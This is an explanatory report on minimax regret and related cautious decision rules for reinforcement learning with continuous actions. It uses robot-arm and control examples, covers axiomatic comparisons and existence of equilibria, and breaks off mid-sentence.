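# Minimax regret and other cautious decision rules for reinforcement learning with continuous actions

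## What problem do cautious decision rules solve?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, to make a series of decisions. After each action, the environment changes and returns a number, the reward, and training adjusts the agent's behaviour to maximise the total reward. Ordinary training aims for a high average total in one environment, usually a simulator. Cautious decision rules set a different target, for cases where nobody knows exactly which environment the agent will meet in use. Minimax regret, the main rule in this report, compares each behaviour with the best possible one in every environment considered possible, and selects the behaviour whose largest shortfall is smallest. The statistician Abraham Wald founded this line of work in the 1940s with the maximin rule, which ranks decisions by their worst outcome. In 1951, Leonard Jimmie Savage proposed ranking them by their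 worst shortfall instead.

Take a robot arm that has to lift a closed box and hold it steady. Its controller sets a motor torque a, as a fraction of the motor's maximum, anywhere between −1 and 1. Holding the box takes a torque θ that depends on the weight inside, and the engineers know only that θ lies between 0.3 and 0.7. With too little torque the box drops. With too much the arm jerks upwards, which wastes energy and wears the gears. Suppose the engineers price a shortfall at 50 per unit of torque and an excess at 2 per unit:

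r(a, θ) = −50 · max(θ − a, 0) − 2 · max(a − θ, 0)

If they knew θ, they would set a = θ and lose nothing. Since they don't, a natural choice is a = 0.5, the best torque for the middle value of θ. The loss is then zero for a middling box but 10 for the heaviest. A torque of 0.7 is exactly right only for the heaviest box, but its loss is never more than 0.8, which occurs with the lightest.

A bigger penalty for drops would not fix the best-guess controller. If the penalty were 5,000 instead of 50, the best torque under the assumption θ = 0.5 would still be exactly 0.5, because under that assumption nothing drops at 0.5. The penalty affects the choice of torque only if the calculation includes the possibility that the box is heavier. On a more practical level, Rigter (2022) argues in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that large penalties make the already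 difficult job of designing a reward function harder and obscure what the algorithm is optimising.

### States, policies and returns

Lifting usually takes a sequence of choices. The arm reads its joint angles and speeds, sets a torque, and repeats this many times. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function R(s, a), a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

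A policy π is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions. The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so a γ below 1 gives later rewards less weight. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, translates γ into a planning horizon, so that with decisions every 0.1 seconds, γ = 0.95 corresponds to looking about two seconds ahead. With a very short horizon, a robot arm's controller is barely penalized for a motion that ends in a drop three seconds later.

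The unknown quantities go into the environment parameter θ. In the example θ is one number; in a real arm it might hold the load, the friction in each joint and the delay in the motors. Each value of θ fixes its own transition and reward functions, so the engineers face a whole collection of MDPs and the arm will meet one of them. Three quantities then do most of the work:

- J(π, θ), the expected return of policy π in environment θ;
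- J*(θ) = sup_π J(π, θ), the best expected return that any policy can reach in θ ("sup" is the least upper bound, which equals the maximum whenever a maximum exists);
- Reg(π, θ) = J*(θ) − J(π, θ), the regret, which is never negative.

For the single lift, J*(θ) is 0 whatever the box weighs, so the regret of a torque is minus its return. Normally, though, a heavier box takes more energy even when the arm handles it perfectly, so J*(θ) falls as θ rises, and a policy can have both a low return and a low regret in the same environment.

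Policies may also have memory. An arm can estimate the box's weight from how it responds in the first tenth of a second, then adjust. The definitions stay the same, and the comparison still puts the policy at a slight disadvantage, because J*(θ) is achieved by a policy that may be tailored to θ from the first instant.

### Choosing from a continuum

With one motor, the action set is the interval [−1, 1]. With d motors, it is [−1, 1]^d, the set of all lists of d numbers between −1 and 1. Doses and patrol allocations are also continuous, though their action sets have different shapes.

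When a problem has a small, finite number of states and actions, an algorithm can keep a table of Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It finds the best action in a state by scanning that state's row for the largest entry. Q-learning, the classic method of this kind, scans a row both to choose an action and to compute its training target, r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′), from the observed reward r and next state s′.

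When actions are continuous, the row has infinitely many entries, so a neural network has to replace the table. Each "max" then becomes an optimisation problem over a function that may have many peaks, and the algorithm must solve it again for every decision and every training example. A grid helps little, because ten settings for each of seven joints make ten million combinations. Murphy describes several ways to find the maximum. Some methods search by sampling (the cross-entropy method), one uses mixed-integer programming, which exploits the piecewise-linear form of certain networks, and another quantises each action dimension separately.

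Policy-gradient methods avoid the maximum. The policy is a neural network with weights φ that takes a state and outputs the centre and spread of a bell curve for each motor. The agent draws its torques from these curves and clips them to [−1, 1]. Training moves φ in the direction of the average of Q(s, a) ∇_φ log π_φ(a | s), which makes torques more likely the better the returns that followed them. This average is very noisy because it comes from a limited number of sampled episodes. Actor-critic methods reduce the noise by training a second network, the critic, to predict returns, so that the update to the policy (the actor) depends on whether an action did better or worse than predicted. In one well-known variant, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), the actor outputs a single torque for each motor instead of a bell curve, and training moves those torques in the direction that increases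 the critic's prediction, ∇_a Q(s, a). In effect, the actor learns to approximate the maximising action that Q-learning would have had to find.

Murphy notes that policy-gradient methods provably converge to a local optimum for many common classes of policy, but that optimum need not be the best policy overall. This is a bigger problem for regret than for ordinary training, because the definition of regret contains J*(θ), which must be estimated by the same imperfect methods. If training stops short of the true best in some environment, the estimate of J*(θ) is too low, and so is the estimated regret of every policy measured against it.

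### What the agent does not know

Engineers can describe their ignorance of θ with an uncertainty set or a belief. An uncertainty set Θ contains the values they consider possible, without assigning them probabilities; in the example, Θ = [0.3, 0.7]. A belief is a probability distribution over θ. Robust methods start from an uncertainty set. Bayesian methods start from a belief, which the agent can update as it observes how the environment responds.

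The damage to the box came from replacing the whole range of θ with its midpoint, not from maximising expected return. Suppose the engineers believe that every θ between 0.3 and 0.7 is equally likely. Under that belief, a torque of 0.5 has an average cost of 2.6, a torque of 0.7 has an average cost of 0.4, and the average cost is lowest at a torque of about 0.68. An agent that maximises its expected return under this belief therefore behaves quite carefully.

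But the answer is only as reliable as the belief it is based on. If the engineers put 98% of the probability on the lighter half of the range and 2% on the heavier half, spread evenly within each half, the best torque drops back to about 0.50 and the heaviest box again costs about 10. That risk is sensible if the 98% comes from weighing thousands of boxes, but not if someone made up the figure to fill in a required setting in the software.

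With a set, the engineers don't have to invent probabilities, but they still have to decide where it ends. Suppose one of them cannot rule out a box full of lead and stretches Θ to [0.3, 1]. A rule that guards against the worst case must then set the torque close to 1, which jerks nearly every ordinary box. Rigter calls this the main shortcoming of the robust approach, which may sacrifice performance in the vast majority of cases to improve a highly unlikely worst case. Minimax regret is one attempt to reduce this sacrifice, and whether it succeeds depends on the problem.

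Sets and beliefs over θ both describe epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that more data can reduce. Weighing the box would remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that remains when θ is known. Even after the box is weighed, the gripper may slip on one lift in a hundred. The boundary between the two depends partly on what the model includes. Rigter gives the example of an aggressive treatment that works best for most patients but harms a minority. The harm looks random to a doctor who knows only the overall frequencies, but if a blood test could identify the vulnerable patients, much of the uncertainty would be epistemic.

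The distinction matters because J(π, θ) already averages over the aleatoric part. A rule built on J therefore guards against a bad θ, but not against bad luck under that θ. Rigter considers this a natural choice when the same policy will run many times, since the fluctuations between runs average out. It is a poor choice when a single bad run is unacceptable. Risk measures such as CVaR, the average of the worst outcomes, address that case.

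### Why the best guess fails so badly

In the example, a nearly correct model does not give a nearly optimal policy. If the engineers assume 0.5 and the truth is 0.52, an error of 4%, the best-guess torque has a cost of 1.0, which is more than the worst-case cost of the 0.7 torque. This happens because the optimum for the guessed model is right at the edge of a sharp rise in cost. Such optima are common in control, because the efficient action often leaves no margin for error. Rigter notes more generally that even small errors in a model of an MDP can produce significant errors in the solution.

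A second mechanism, called maximisation bias or the optimiser's curse, gets worse the harder the algorithm optimises. The largest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. Murphy illustrates this with an agent that can stop and receive 0, or continue to a point where it has many actions to choose from, each with an average reward of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. Stopping is the better choice. But if the agent has ten such actions and has tried each of them once, the highest reward it has seen will be about 1.4 on average, and it will prefer to continue.

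An optimiser can also exploit errors in a learned model of the environment. The problem is clearest in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent trains only on a fixed set of recorded data. The model is accurate near the recorded actions but unreliable elsewhere, and some of its errors will be optimistic. Maximising return in the model pushes the policy towards the actions it overrates, a problem Rigter discusses as model exploitation. An agent that can still interact with the real environment corrects an overestimate by trying the action, but an offline agent first tests it in deployment. Continuous actions probably make this harder to avoid, since no dataset can contain every torque and an actor that follows the slope of a critic can end up far from any torque in the data.

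### Two meanings of minimax regret

The phrase "minimax regret" has two uses in reinforcement learning, and papers do not always say which they intend. Savage's rule, which is the subject here, picks the policy that attains

min_π max_{θ ∈ Θ} Reg(π, θ).

The engineers fix the policy before deployment, and the measure is its expected shortfall over one episode in the least favourable environment.

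In the theory of learning algorithms, "regret" usually means cumulative regret, which is the reward an algorithm loses while learning, compared with always acting optimally, summed over all rounds. Theorists look for the algorithm that minimizes the worst case of this sum over a class of environments. Murphy says they are most interested in how fast the regret grows with time.

Cumulative regret and regret on a single lift can rank the same two controllers in opposite orders. Suppose the arm will lift 10,000 identical boxes, all of the lightest kind. A learning algorithm that loses 10 on each of its first 20 lifts and nothing afterwards has a cumulative regret of 200. A controller fixed at a torque of 0.7 loses 0.8 on every lift, for a cumulative regret of 8,000. The learner is far better over the whole run, but its loss on the first lift is more than twelve times as large, and that lift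 may be the only one that matters if the box holds something fragile.

Cumulative regret equals Savage's regret, Reg(π, θ), if we treat all 10,000 lifts as one long, undiscounted episode and the learning algorithm as a policy with memory. In practice, cumulative regret suits problems where mistakes are tolerable and the agent can learn from them, while Rigter argues, for uncertain MDPs, that Savage's regret suits problems where exploring the real environment is not feasible and the policy has to be settled in advance.

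## What does minimax regret recommend, and how does it differ from other cautious rules?

For the robot arm and the closed box, regret was minus the return, so maximin and minimax regret both give a torque of about 0.685. At that torque, the regret is 0.77 for both the lightest and the heaviest box. The two rules can differ only when the best achievable return varies between environments.

A small example is enough to separate them. An agent decides once how hard to push, a. Each unit of push earns θ, which may be negative, and pushing costs a²/2 in energy:

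r(a, θ) = θa − a²/2, with θ somewhere in [−1, 3].

An agent that knew θ would choose a = θ and earn r*(θ) = θ²/2, which is 4.5 when θ = 3 and 0 when θ = 0.

### Four rules on one problem

Maximin picks the action with the highest worst-case reward, max_a min_θ r(a, θ). For any positive push, the worst case is θ = −1, where the reward is −a − a²/2. For any negative push, it is θ = 3, where the reward is also below zero. Only a = 0 rules out a loss, so maximin recommends not pushing.

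Minimax regret solves min_a max_θ [r*(θ) − r(a, θ)]. The regret in brackets equals (θ − a)²/2, which is largest at whichever end of the interval is further from a. The rule therefore picks the midpoint, a = 1, where the regret is 2 at both ends. If θ is −1, the agent receives a reward of −1.5.

The other two rules need a belief; take a uniform one over [−1, 3]. CVaR at level α is the mean of the worst fraction α of rewards. A formula that also works for awkward distributions is

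CVaR_α(r) = max_c { c − E[max(c − r, 0)]/α },

where the best c is the reward that cuts off the worst fraction. With a positive push, the worst rewards come from the lowest values of θ, those between −1 and −1 + 4α, and their average is 2α − 1. The CVaR of the reward is then (2α − 1)a − a²/2, so the best push is max(0, 2α − 1). At α = 1 this is the ordinary best mean, a push of 1. At α = 0.5 or below, it is 0, the same as maximin.

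The entropic criterion scores an action by −(1/λ) ln E[exp(−λr)]. The exponential gives low rewards more weight than high ones, and the positive number λ sets how much more. When λ is small, the score is roughly the mean reward minus λ/2 times its variance. The best push is about 0.44 for λ = 1 and about 0.15 for λ = 5. As λ grows, the best push shrinks towards 0 but never reaches it, because a very small push has a positive mean reward and almost no variance.

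| Rule | Push | Worst reward | Largest regret | Mean reward, uniform belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Entropic, λ = 1 | 0.44 | −0.54 | 3.27 | 0.34 |
| CVaR, α = 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.63 | 3.13 | 0.38 |
| Minimax regret | 1 | −1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

Minimax regret also gets the best mean reward here, but only because the mean of the uniform belief happens to be the midpoint of the interval. If the engineers thought low values of θ more likely, so that its mean was 0.2, a push of 0.2 would have the best mean reward, but the minimax-regret push would still be 1.

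Both belief-based rules can be read as worst cases over reweighted beliefs. CVaR is the lowest mean reward under any reweighting that multiplies no probability by more than 1/α. The entropic score allows any reweighting and is the lowest value of the mean reward plus a penalty, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another) divided by λ. Adusumilli (2026), in *You've Got to Be Efficient*, combines this use of the divergence with complete ignorance about θ. The paper starts with a statistical model paired with every possible prior belief, expands that set by a Kullback–Leibler radius to allow for errors in the model, and shows that the best decision is a minimax decision with an exponentially tilted loss. In robotics, the search over priors covers the unknown load, and the tilt covers a simulator whose physics is slightly wrong.

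### The menu changes the choice

If a weaker motor limits a to between −2 and 2, maximin, CVaR and the entropic criterion give the same answers as before, because each scores an action by that action's own rewards. The minimax regret choice changes from 1 to 0.875, even though none of the rules had picked anything above 1.

The weaker motor changes the choice because it lowers r*(θ) at θ = 3. The best push there used to be 3, for a reward of 4.5, and is now 2, for a reward of 4. A push of 1 still earns 2.5 at θ = 3, so its regret there drops from 2 to 1.5, while its regret at θ = −1 is still 2. The two regrets are equal when (a + 1)²/2 = 4 − 3a + a²/2, which gives a = 0.875 and a largest regret of about 1.76. With a motor limit of 1, the choice falls to 0.5, even though the original push of 1 is still available.

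Decision theorists call this effect menu dependence, where the menu is the set of available actions. It looks like a mistake, since the consequences of pushing 1 or 0.875 have not changed. A defender would answer that regret measures how far a controller falls short of the best available action, and that when θ is high, this shortfall is smaller for a motor that cannot push beyond 2. If the engineers want to limit this shortfall, they should expect the recommended push to depend on the hardware.

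The action that minimax regret recommends can depend on the actuator limits, so they are part of the problem statement. Suppose the simulator allows pushes up to 3 but the real motor saturates at 2. The engineers will then compute regret against rewards that no controller on that motor can earn, and get a recommended push of 1 instead of 0.875. Two machines doing the same job with different motors can therefore get different recommendations, even when both could carry out either one. The limits matter only if they rule out an action that would be best for some θ in the uncertainty set, so here a limit of 5 gives the same answer as a limit of 3.

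In sequential problems, the menu is the class of policies the engineers allow, and J*(θ) is the best return within that class. In the same way, restricting the class, for example to policies without memory, can change which policy minimax regret recommends.

Menu dependence can also send pairwise comparisons round in a circle. Take three controllers and three possible environments, with these rewards:

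- A earns 0, 2 and 4;
- B earns 2, 4 and 0;
- C earns 4, 0 and 2.

When only A and B are available, A's maximum regret is 2 and B's is 4, so minimax regret picks A. It likewise picks B over C, and C over A. When all three are available, they tie. Anyone who tunes a controller by comparing two options at a time and keeping the winner can therefore cycle forever. To avoid this, engineers have to compute regret over all the options at once.

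### Which axioms single out the rule?

Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, began the axiomatic comparison of such criteria, asking which conditions on a ranking force which rule. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, give a revised version that puts maximin and minimax regret side by side. They work with finitely many actions and states (a state corresponds to a value of θ), and both rules satisfy six conditions:

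- Within a menu, the ranking is complete and transitive.
- The labels of actions and states make no difference.
- An action that is strictly better in every state ranks higher.
- The ranking survives small changes in the rewards (continuity).
- Splitting a state into two identical copies changes nothing.
- A coin toss between two equally ranked actions is at least as good as either.

The condition about splitting states rules out the uniform belief, because splitting a state in two would raise its total probability. The condition about coin tosses allows random choice, which lowers the largest regret in some problems, though not in this example.

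The rules also differ on independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding an action to the menu never changes the ranking of the others. Maximin satisfies this condition, but minimax regret satisfies only a weaker version, which applies when the added action is not the sole best choice in any state. In the example, every push between 2 and 3 was the sole best choice for some θ, so the weaker version permits the shift from 1 to 0.875.

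In exchange, minimax regret satisfies a strong independence condition that maximin violates: a cost that depends on θ but not on the action should not affect the choice. For example, suppose we add −2θ to the reward to represent a pump elsewhere in the plant that draws more power when θ is high. The extra term appears in both r*(θ) and r(a, θ) and cancels, so the regret of every push is unchanged and minimax regret still picks 1. Maximin changes its choice from 0 to 2, because a push of 2 gives a total of exactly −2 whatever θ is, and every other push can do worse. The CVaR choice at α = 0.75 moves from 0.5 to 1.5.

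Maximin satisfies only a limited form of this condition, in which the extra cost is the same in every state. Puppe and Schlag prove that, given the six shared conditions, maximin is the only rule that satisfies this limited form and full independence of irrelevant alternatives. They also prove that, given the same six conditions, minimax regret is the only rule that satisfies strong independence and the weaker menu condition. No rule can therefore satisfy the six conditions together with strong independence and full independence of irrelevant alternatives, because it would have to be both maximin and minimax regret.

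*Statistical decisions under ambiguity* (Stoye, 2011) reaches a similar result for statistical problems in which each model of the world gives its own probabilities, but the models themselves have no known probabilities. There too, the independence axiom of ordinary expected-utility theory selects minimax regret over maximin.

The failure of menu independence can be used to define perceived ambiguity. For an agent with a single belief, expected regret is E[r*(θ)] − E[r(a, θ)], and the first term is the same for every action. Minimising expected regret is then the same as maximising expected reward, so the menu does not affect how the agent ranks actions. The menu can matter only when the agent does not commit to one belief. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) therefore identifies the ambiguity that a decision maker perceives with violations of independence of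 irrelevant alternatives.

Puppe and Schlag show that the uniqueness results hold only if the ranges of possible rewards in different states overlap. If every reward in the "good" states exceeds every reward in the "bad" ones, Milnor's axioms for maximin are also consistent with ignoring the bad states altogether. A similar problem arises for minimax regret. Reward ranges could easily fail to overlap in control, for instance if even the best policy on an icy road scores below the worst policy on a dry one. The axioms would then not determine which road the engineers should worry about.

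### Regret or maximin?

The usual complaint about maximin is that it accepts any loss in other states to improve the worst case slightly. In Puppe and Schlag's example, one action yields 0 in the bad state and 20 in the good one, while the other yields 1 and 10. Maximin recommends the second action, which gains 1 in the bad state and loses 10 in the good one. Minimax regret recommends the first, because it falls short of the better action by at most 1, compared with 10 for the second. If the second action yielded 19.5 in the good state, its largest shortfall would be only 0.5, and minimax regret would recommend it instead. Minimax regret therefore depends on the size of the gaps between actions in both states, whereas maximin depends only on each action's worst payoff.

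Maximin can also fail to recommend anything. Guggenberger and Huang (2025), in *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play*, study a policymaker who must pick a treatment after seeing trial data, and note that every policy is often a maximin policy. If the uncertainty set includes a world in which all treatments always fail, then every policy has a worst-case success rate of 0, including a policy that ignores the data. Every policy also has a regret of 0 in that world, so the minimax-regret choice depends only on worlds where the choice of treatment makes a difference. Guggenberger and Huang report a minimax regret of about 0.007 with 300 observations on each of two treatments. This means that some rule for using the data gets within 0.7 percentage points of the better treatment's success rate, whatever the true rates are.

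In *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security*, Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2021) chose minimax regret for planning ranger patrols against poachers whose behaviour is uncertain. They chose it because they considered it less conservative than maximin and better grounded in psychology.

The first reason is right about the pushing example, but being less conservative is not always an advantage. If the uncertainty set grows from [−1, 3] to [−1, 5], the minimax-regret push doubles to 2 and the possible loss at θ = −1 rises from 1.5 to 4, while maximin still recommends 0. An engineer who adds optimistic scenarios, perhaps to be thorough, therefore makes the machine push harder. Far-fetched scenarios like the box full of lead can distort minimax regret at either end of the set.

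The second reason is weak for machines. Bonanno (2021), in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, shows what follows from treating regret literally as a feeling. In three possible states, the first action pays 10, 10 and 2 dollars, the second pays 1, 30 and 1, and the third pays 4, 18 and 7. Their largest regrets are 20, 9 and 12, so the standard rule picks the second, even though it pays only one dollar in two of the three states. Maximin would pick the third, which guarantees 4. But if people feel regret only when they know that another action would have done better, and they learn only their own payoff, the rule picks the first action. People who take it and receive 10 dollars can't tell whether they missed the 30. This may well describe people, but a badly set controller wastes energy even if nobody learns that another setting would have been better.

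A more serious objection is that regret does not distinguish a missed gain from an actual loss. With a push of 1, the regret is 2 both at θ = 3, where the reward is 2.5 but could have been 4.5, and at θ = −1, where the reward is −1.5 but could have been 0.5. If the second outcome breaks the machine, the two are not equally bad. The standard reply is that the reward function should already reflect how bad a breakage is. That is fair in principle, but it relies entirely on specifying the reward correctly.

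Engineers could instead impose a floor on the reward and minimise regret among the pushes that meet it. This works, but menu dependence makes it ambiguous. If the reward must never fall below −1, for example, the choice is 0.73 when the benchmark r*(θ) may still use any push, but 0.42 when the floor also removes unsafe pushes from the benchmark. Both choices are defensible, and the specification "minimise regret subject to the floor" does not determine which one the engineers will get.

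Weights can soften the sharp boundary of the uncertainty set. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, multiply the expected regret under each probability measure by that measure's weight before taking the maximum. In the pushing example, if every θ up to 2 has a weight of 1 and every θ above 2 has a weight of 1/4, the choice moves from 1 to 0.5, and the scenarios above 2 stop affecting it. Halpern and Leung introduced weights because an agent that updates each measure in an unweighted set separately does not always learn as it should, whereas weights can fall as evidence comes in. The drawback is that someone has to choose the initial weights, which brings back part of the difficulty of choosing a belief.

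Minimax regret is also harder to compute. Xu and colleagues point out that one cannot simply replace the reward with regret and run a maximin method, because regret depends on the best strategy for each environment. In the pushing example, r*(θ) = θ²/2 is known, so applying maximin to r(a, θ) − θ²/2 gives the right answer, 1. In a sequential problem, finding each value of r*(θ) requires solving a separate reinforcement learning problem.

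The case for minimax regret seems strongest when the reward already measures what matters, a single poor outcome is tolerable, and the best achievable reward varies a lot between environments. When the main concern is keeping the outcome above some level, maximin or an explicit floor addresses it directly. In the pump example, maximin's push of 2 looks sensible if the push and the pump both drain one battery that must not run flat, but absurd if someone else supplies the pump's power.

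### Cautious control and the turn-off phenomenon

Control engineers arrived at a different kind of caution, one that involves no worst case. Suppose a system is at x and should be at 0. An action u moves it to x + bu, where the gain b is unknown, and the cost is the square of the remaining error. The mean cost is

E[(x + bu)²] = x² + 2xu E[b] + u² E[b²],

and the action that minimises it is u = −x · E[b]/E[b²]. Since E[b²] is the squared mean plus the variance, more uncertainty about b means a smaller action.

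If x = 1 and b has mean 1 and variance 1, the formula gives the cautious action u = −0.5. Certainty-equivalence control, which treats b as equal to its best guess of 1, gives u = −1. The expected cost is 0.5 for the cautious action and 1 for the best-guess action. Taking no action also has an expected cost of 1, so the best-guess action is no better on average than doing nothing.

In the pushing example, maximising the mean reward produced no caution because the reward was linear in θ, so only the mean of θ mattered. Here it does produce caution, because the cost is quadratic in b and a larger action magnifies the effect of uncertainty about b.

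If actions are unlimited, minimax regret cannot single out an action in this problem. Suppose x = 1 and the gain b can lie anywhere in [0, 2]. When b is barely above zero, some enormous action would cancel the error completely, so every u between −1 and 0 has the same worst-case regret, 1. Guggenberger and Huang criticize maximin for the same failure. The rule's dependence on the menu of actions helps here, because a motor limit of |u| ≤ 1 removes the enormous actions from the benchmark. Minimax regret then gives u = −0.71, while a uniform belief over the same range of b would give −0.75.

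In *Adaptive Control*, Åström (1987) derives the cautious formula for repeated decisions, in which the system drifts under random noise and the controller updates its estimate of b after each step. He also calls this myopic control, because it minimises only the next step's loss. The controller can get stuck taking small actions, because it can learn b only by acting and observing the result. The information from one step grows with u², so a small action provides almost no information about b.

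Suppose the estimate of b is 0.1 with variance 1, the noise has variance 1, and x = 1. The cautious action is about −0.1, and observing its effect lowers the variance of the estimate by only 1%. If b also drifts, adding 0.05 to the variance at every step, the variance is higher after the step than before it. The next action will then be even smaller unless the error x has grown. Certainty-equivalence control would have applied u = −10, which might wreck the machine but would have given a much more precise estimate of b.

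Engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon, and have known of it at least since Wittenmark's *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (1971). According to the Technical University of Denmark's lecture slides *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (DTU Compute, 2025), it usually occurs when the gain or the control signal is small, and cautious controllers therefore suit systems whose parameters are constant or nearly so, but are unsuitable for general time-varying systems.

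Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, measured how much a controller loses by not experimenting. They simulated seven versions of a two-period system with an unknown gain, and searched for the best first action in each using 10,000 random runs per candidate. In five versions the best action was smaller than the certainty-equivalence action, so caution helped. In one version the prior mean of the gain was exactly 0, so the controller could not predict which direction an action would push the system. Four of the five approximate methods took no action in the first period, at an average cost of 24.10. The best first action was 1.67, which reduced the cost by 27%, to 17.60. The fifth method, Bar-Shalom and Tse's own, puts an explicit value on future information. It chose 2.40, at a cost of 18.70. It was not clearly the best method in the other versions,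 and they concluded that no algorithm was consistently superior. The simulation's two periods also left little time to benefit from an experiment.

The full solution is dual control, which minimises the expected cost over the whole horizon and so accounts for the information an action will provide as well as its direct effect. *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain* (Åström and Helmersson, 1986) computes this solution numerically for the system above with a constant gain. Åström reports that the optimal action is close to the cautious one when the error is large, but larger than both the cautious and certainty-equivalence actions when the error is moderate and the estimate is poor. In his simulation with a gain that varied tenfold and changed sign halfway through, the dual controller alternated between caution and deliberate probing, and worked with little difficulty.

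Exact dual control is feasible only for very small problems, because the controller must plan over every state of knowledge it might reach. *Adaptive dual control* (2002) describes an option that requires less computation, which keeps the one-step calculation and adds a term to the loss that reflects the quality of the parameter estimates. This term must depend on the action about to be chosen, because otherwise it would not encourage probing.

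## What goes wrong mathematically when there are infinitely many actions?

With a few actions and a few environments, a minimax-regret action can be found from a table. Each row lists one action's regret in every environment, and the minimax-regret action is the one whose largest regret is smallest. With a continuum of actions, the table can't be written down, and several guarantees from the finite case can fail. Some of the problems below come from the continuum itself, while others already occur with two or three actions and become worse with a continuum.

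### A best action may not exist

Suppose the reward for running a motor equals its power setting a, which ranges from 0 to 1, except that a breaker trips at a = 1 and the reward there is 0. Then no setting is best, because any setting below 1 gives a lower reward than the setting halfway between it and 1, and a = 1 gives no reward.

Regret still makes sense here because J* is a least upper bound. It equals 1 even though no action earns 1, so a setting of 0.999 has a regret of 0.001. An engineer would accept that setting, but an optimiser that keeps improving is less safe because it moves closer to 1, where the reward vanishes. In 32-bit arithmetic, which is common in neural networks, any number less than about 3 × 10⁻⁸ below 1 rounds to 1, so rounding can move the setting to exactly 1.

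A continuous reward on a compact action set always has a maximum. In finitely many dimensions, "compact" means that the set is bounded and contains its edges. Without the breaker, the reward is continuous and a = 1 is best. Banning a = 1 would not guarantee a maximum, because the remaining set lacks its edge. Boundedness matters too. In the cautious-control problem with an unknown gain, minimax regret could not single out an action until a motor limit removed the enormous ones.

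The proof still works if the reward jumps, as long as the reward takes the higher value at the jump. Such a reward is called upper semicontinuous. For instance, if the motor's range extends to 2 and the breaker trips at any setting above 1, then a = 1 is the best setting. If the reward is upper semicontinuous in every environment and the action set is compact, a one-step problem has a minimax-regret action for any uncertainty set, provided that some action has a finite largest regret. That action may still have no worst environment. For example, if θ can take any value up to but not including 0.7, there is no heaviest box.

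### One action may not be enough

A robot has to grab a handle that is either at position 0 or at position 1, and it can't see which. It reaches for a position a. The reward is 1 for an exact reach and falls in a straight line to 0 at a distance w, the half-width of the peak:

r(a, θ) = max(0, 1 − |a − θ|/w), with θ either 0 or 1.

The best return is 1 in both environments. If w is at most 1/2, every position gives a return of 0 in at least one environment, so each action on its own has a largest regret of 1, including reaching for the middle. But if the robot tosses a fair coin to choose between reaching for 0 and 1, its expected regret is 1/2 wherever the handle is. No other mix does better, because the returns from any one position add up to at most 1 across the two environments, so any mix has an expected return of at most 1/2 in at least one of them.

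The coin's advantage shrinks as the peaks get wider. At w = 0.75, the middle position has a regret of 2/3 in both environments, compared with 1/2 for the coin. From w = 1 upwards, the middle position is at least as good as the coin. More generally, if the action set is convex and the reward is concave in the action for every θ, replacing a mix with its average action never increases the regret, so the agent doesn't need to randomise. The pushing example, with reward θa − a²/2, meets this condition, and a single push of 1 was enough there.

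The coin's guarantee of 1/2 is an average over tosses. After the toss, the regret is either 0 or 1. The guarantee also assumes that the handle's position does not depend on the toss. This is reasonable for a handle, but a poacher who watches the patrols leave can respond to the outcome. Some users will also not accept a random policy. If a hospital chose between two doses by tossing a coin, few patients would be reassured to hear that this lowered the worst-case expected regret.

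A mixed policy makes its random choice once, before the episode, whereas most trained policies randomise afresh at every step, which can increase regret. Suppose a corridor has two junctions, the correct route is either left-left or right-right, and a wrong turn at the first junction ends the run. A policy that tosses a coin at the start and then turns the same way at both junctions has an expected regret of 1/2. A memoryless policy that turns left with probability p at the first junction and q at the second succeeds with probability pq in one environment and (1 − p)(1 − q) in the other. Its worst-case expected regret is lowest at p = q = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. A policy that remembers its first turn can repeat it, which reduces the regret to 1/2 again.

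The usual bell-curve noise also has the wrong shape for the handle problem. If w = 1/2 and the robot can reach beyond 0 and 1, the best bell curve is centred at 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.45. Its regret is about 0.76, because much of its probability falls between the handles.

### When does an equilibrium exist?

We can treat the choice as a game in which the agent picks an action and an imaginary opponent, nature, picks θ to make the regret large. At an equilibrium, neither side gains by switching strategies. The agent's equilibrium strategy is a minimax-regret mix of actions, and nature's is a belief over θ.

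In 1952 Irving Glicksberg proved that such games have an equilibrium in mixed strategies if each player chooses from a compact set and the payoffs are continuous. Kroupa and Votroubek (2021), in *Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games*, explain that the Wasserstein distance is a suitable measure of closeness between mixes in these games. It measures how far probability has to move to turn one mix into another, so "certainly 0.5" is very close to "certainly 0.5001". Total variation distance, a common alternative, treats these two as completely different. Under the Wasserstein distance, the set of all mixes over a compact action set is itself compact and the expected payoff is continuous, so the argument that gave us a best action also works for mixes.

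The equilibrium may need infinitely many actions. Suppose θ can be any angle on a dial, the agent also picks an angle, and the reward falls linearly from 1 at θ to 0 at a distance of w turns. If w = 1/5, choosing among five equally spaced angles with equal probability earns 1/5 on average wherever θ is, and no distribution guarantees more. If w is irrational, only the uniform distribution over the whole dial achieves the best guarantee.

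This is less of a problem in practice than it sounds. Kroupa and Votroubek prove that a version of the double oracle algorithm, which builds up a finite list of actions for each player, reaches an approximate equilibrium in finitely many rounds for any tolerance above zero. A mix of finitely many actions is therefore enough for any such tolerance, though the proof gives no bound on the length of the list. They report that bounds on the number of actions in an exact equilibrium exist only for particular classes of games.

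Continuity, on the other hand, is a real requirement. Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe showed this in 1957 with a game in which one player picks x and the other picks y, both between 0 and 1. The y player pays the x player

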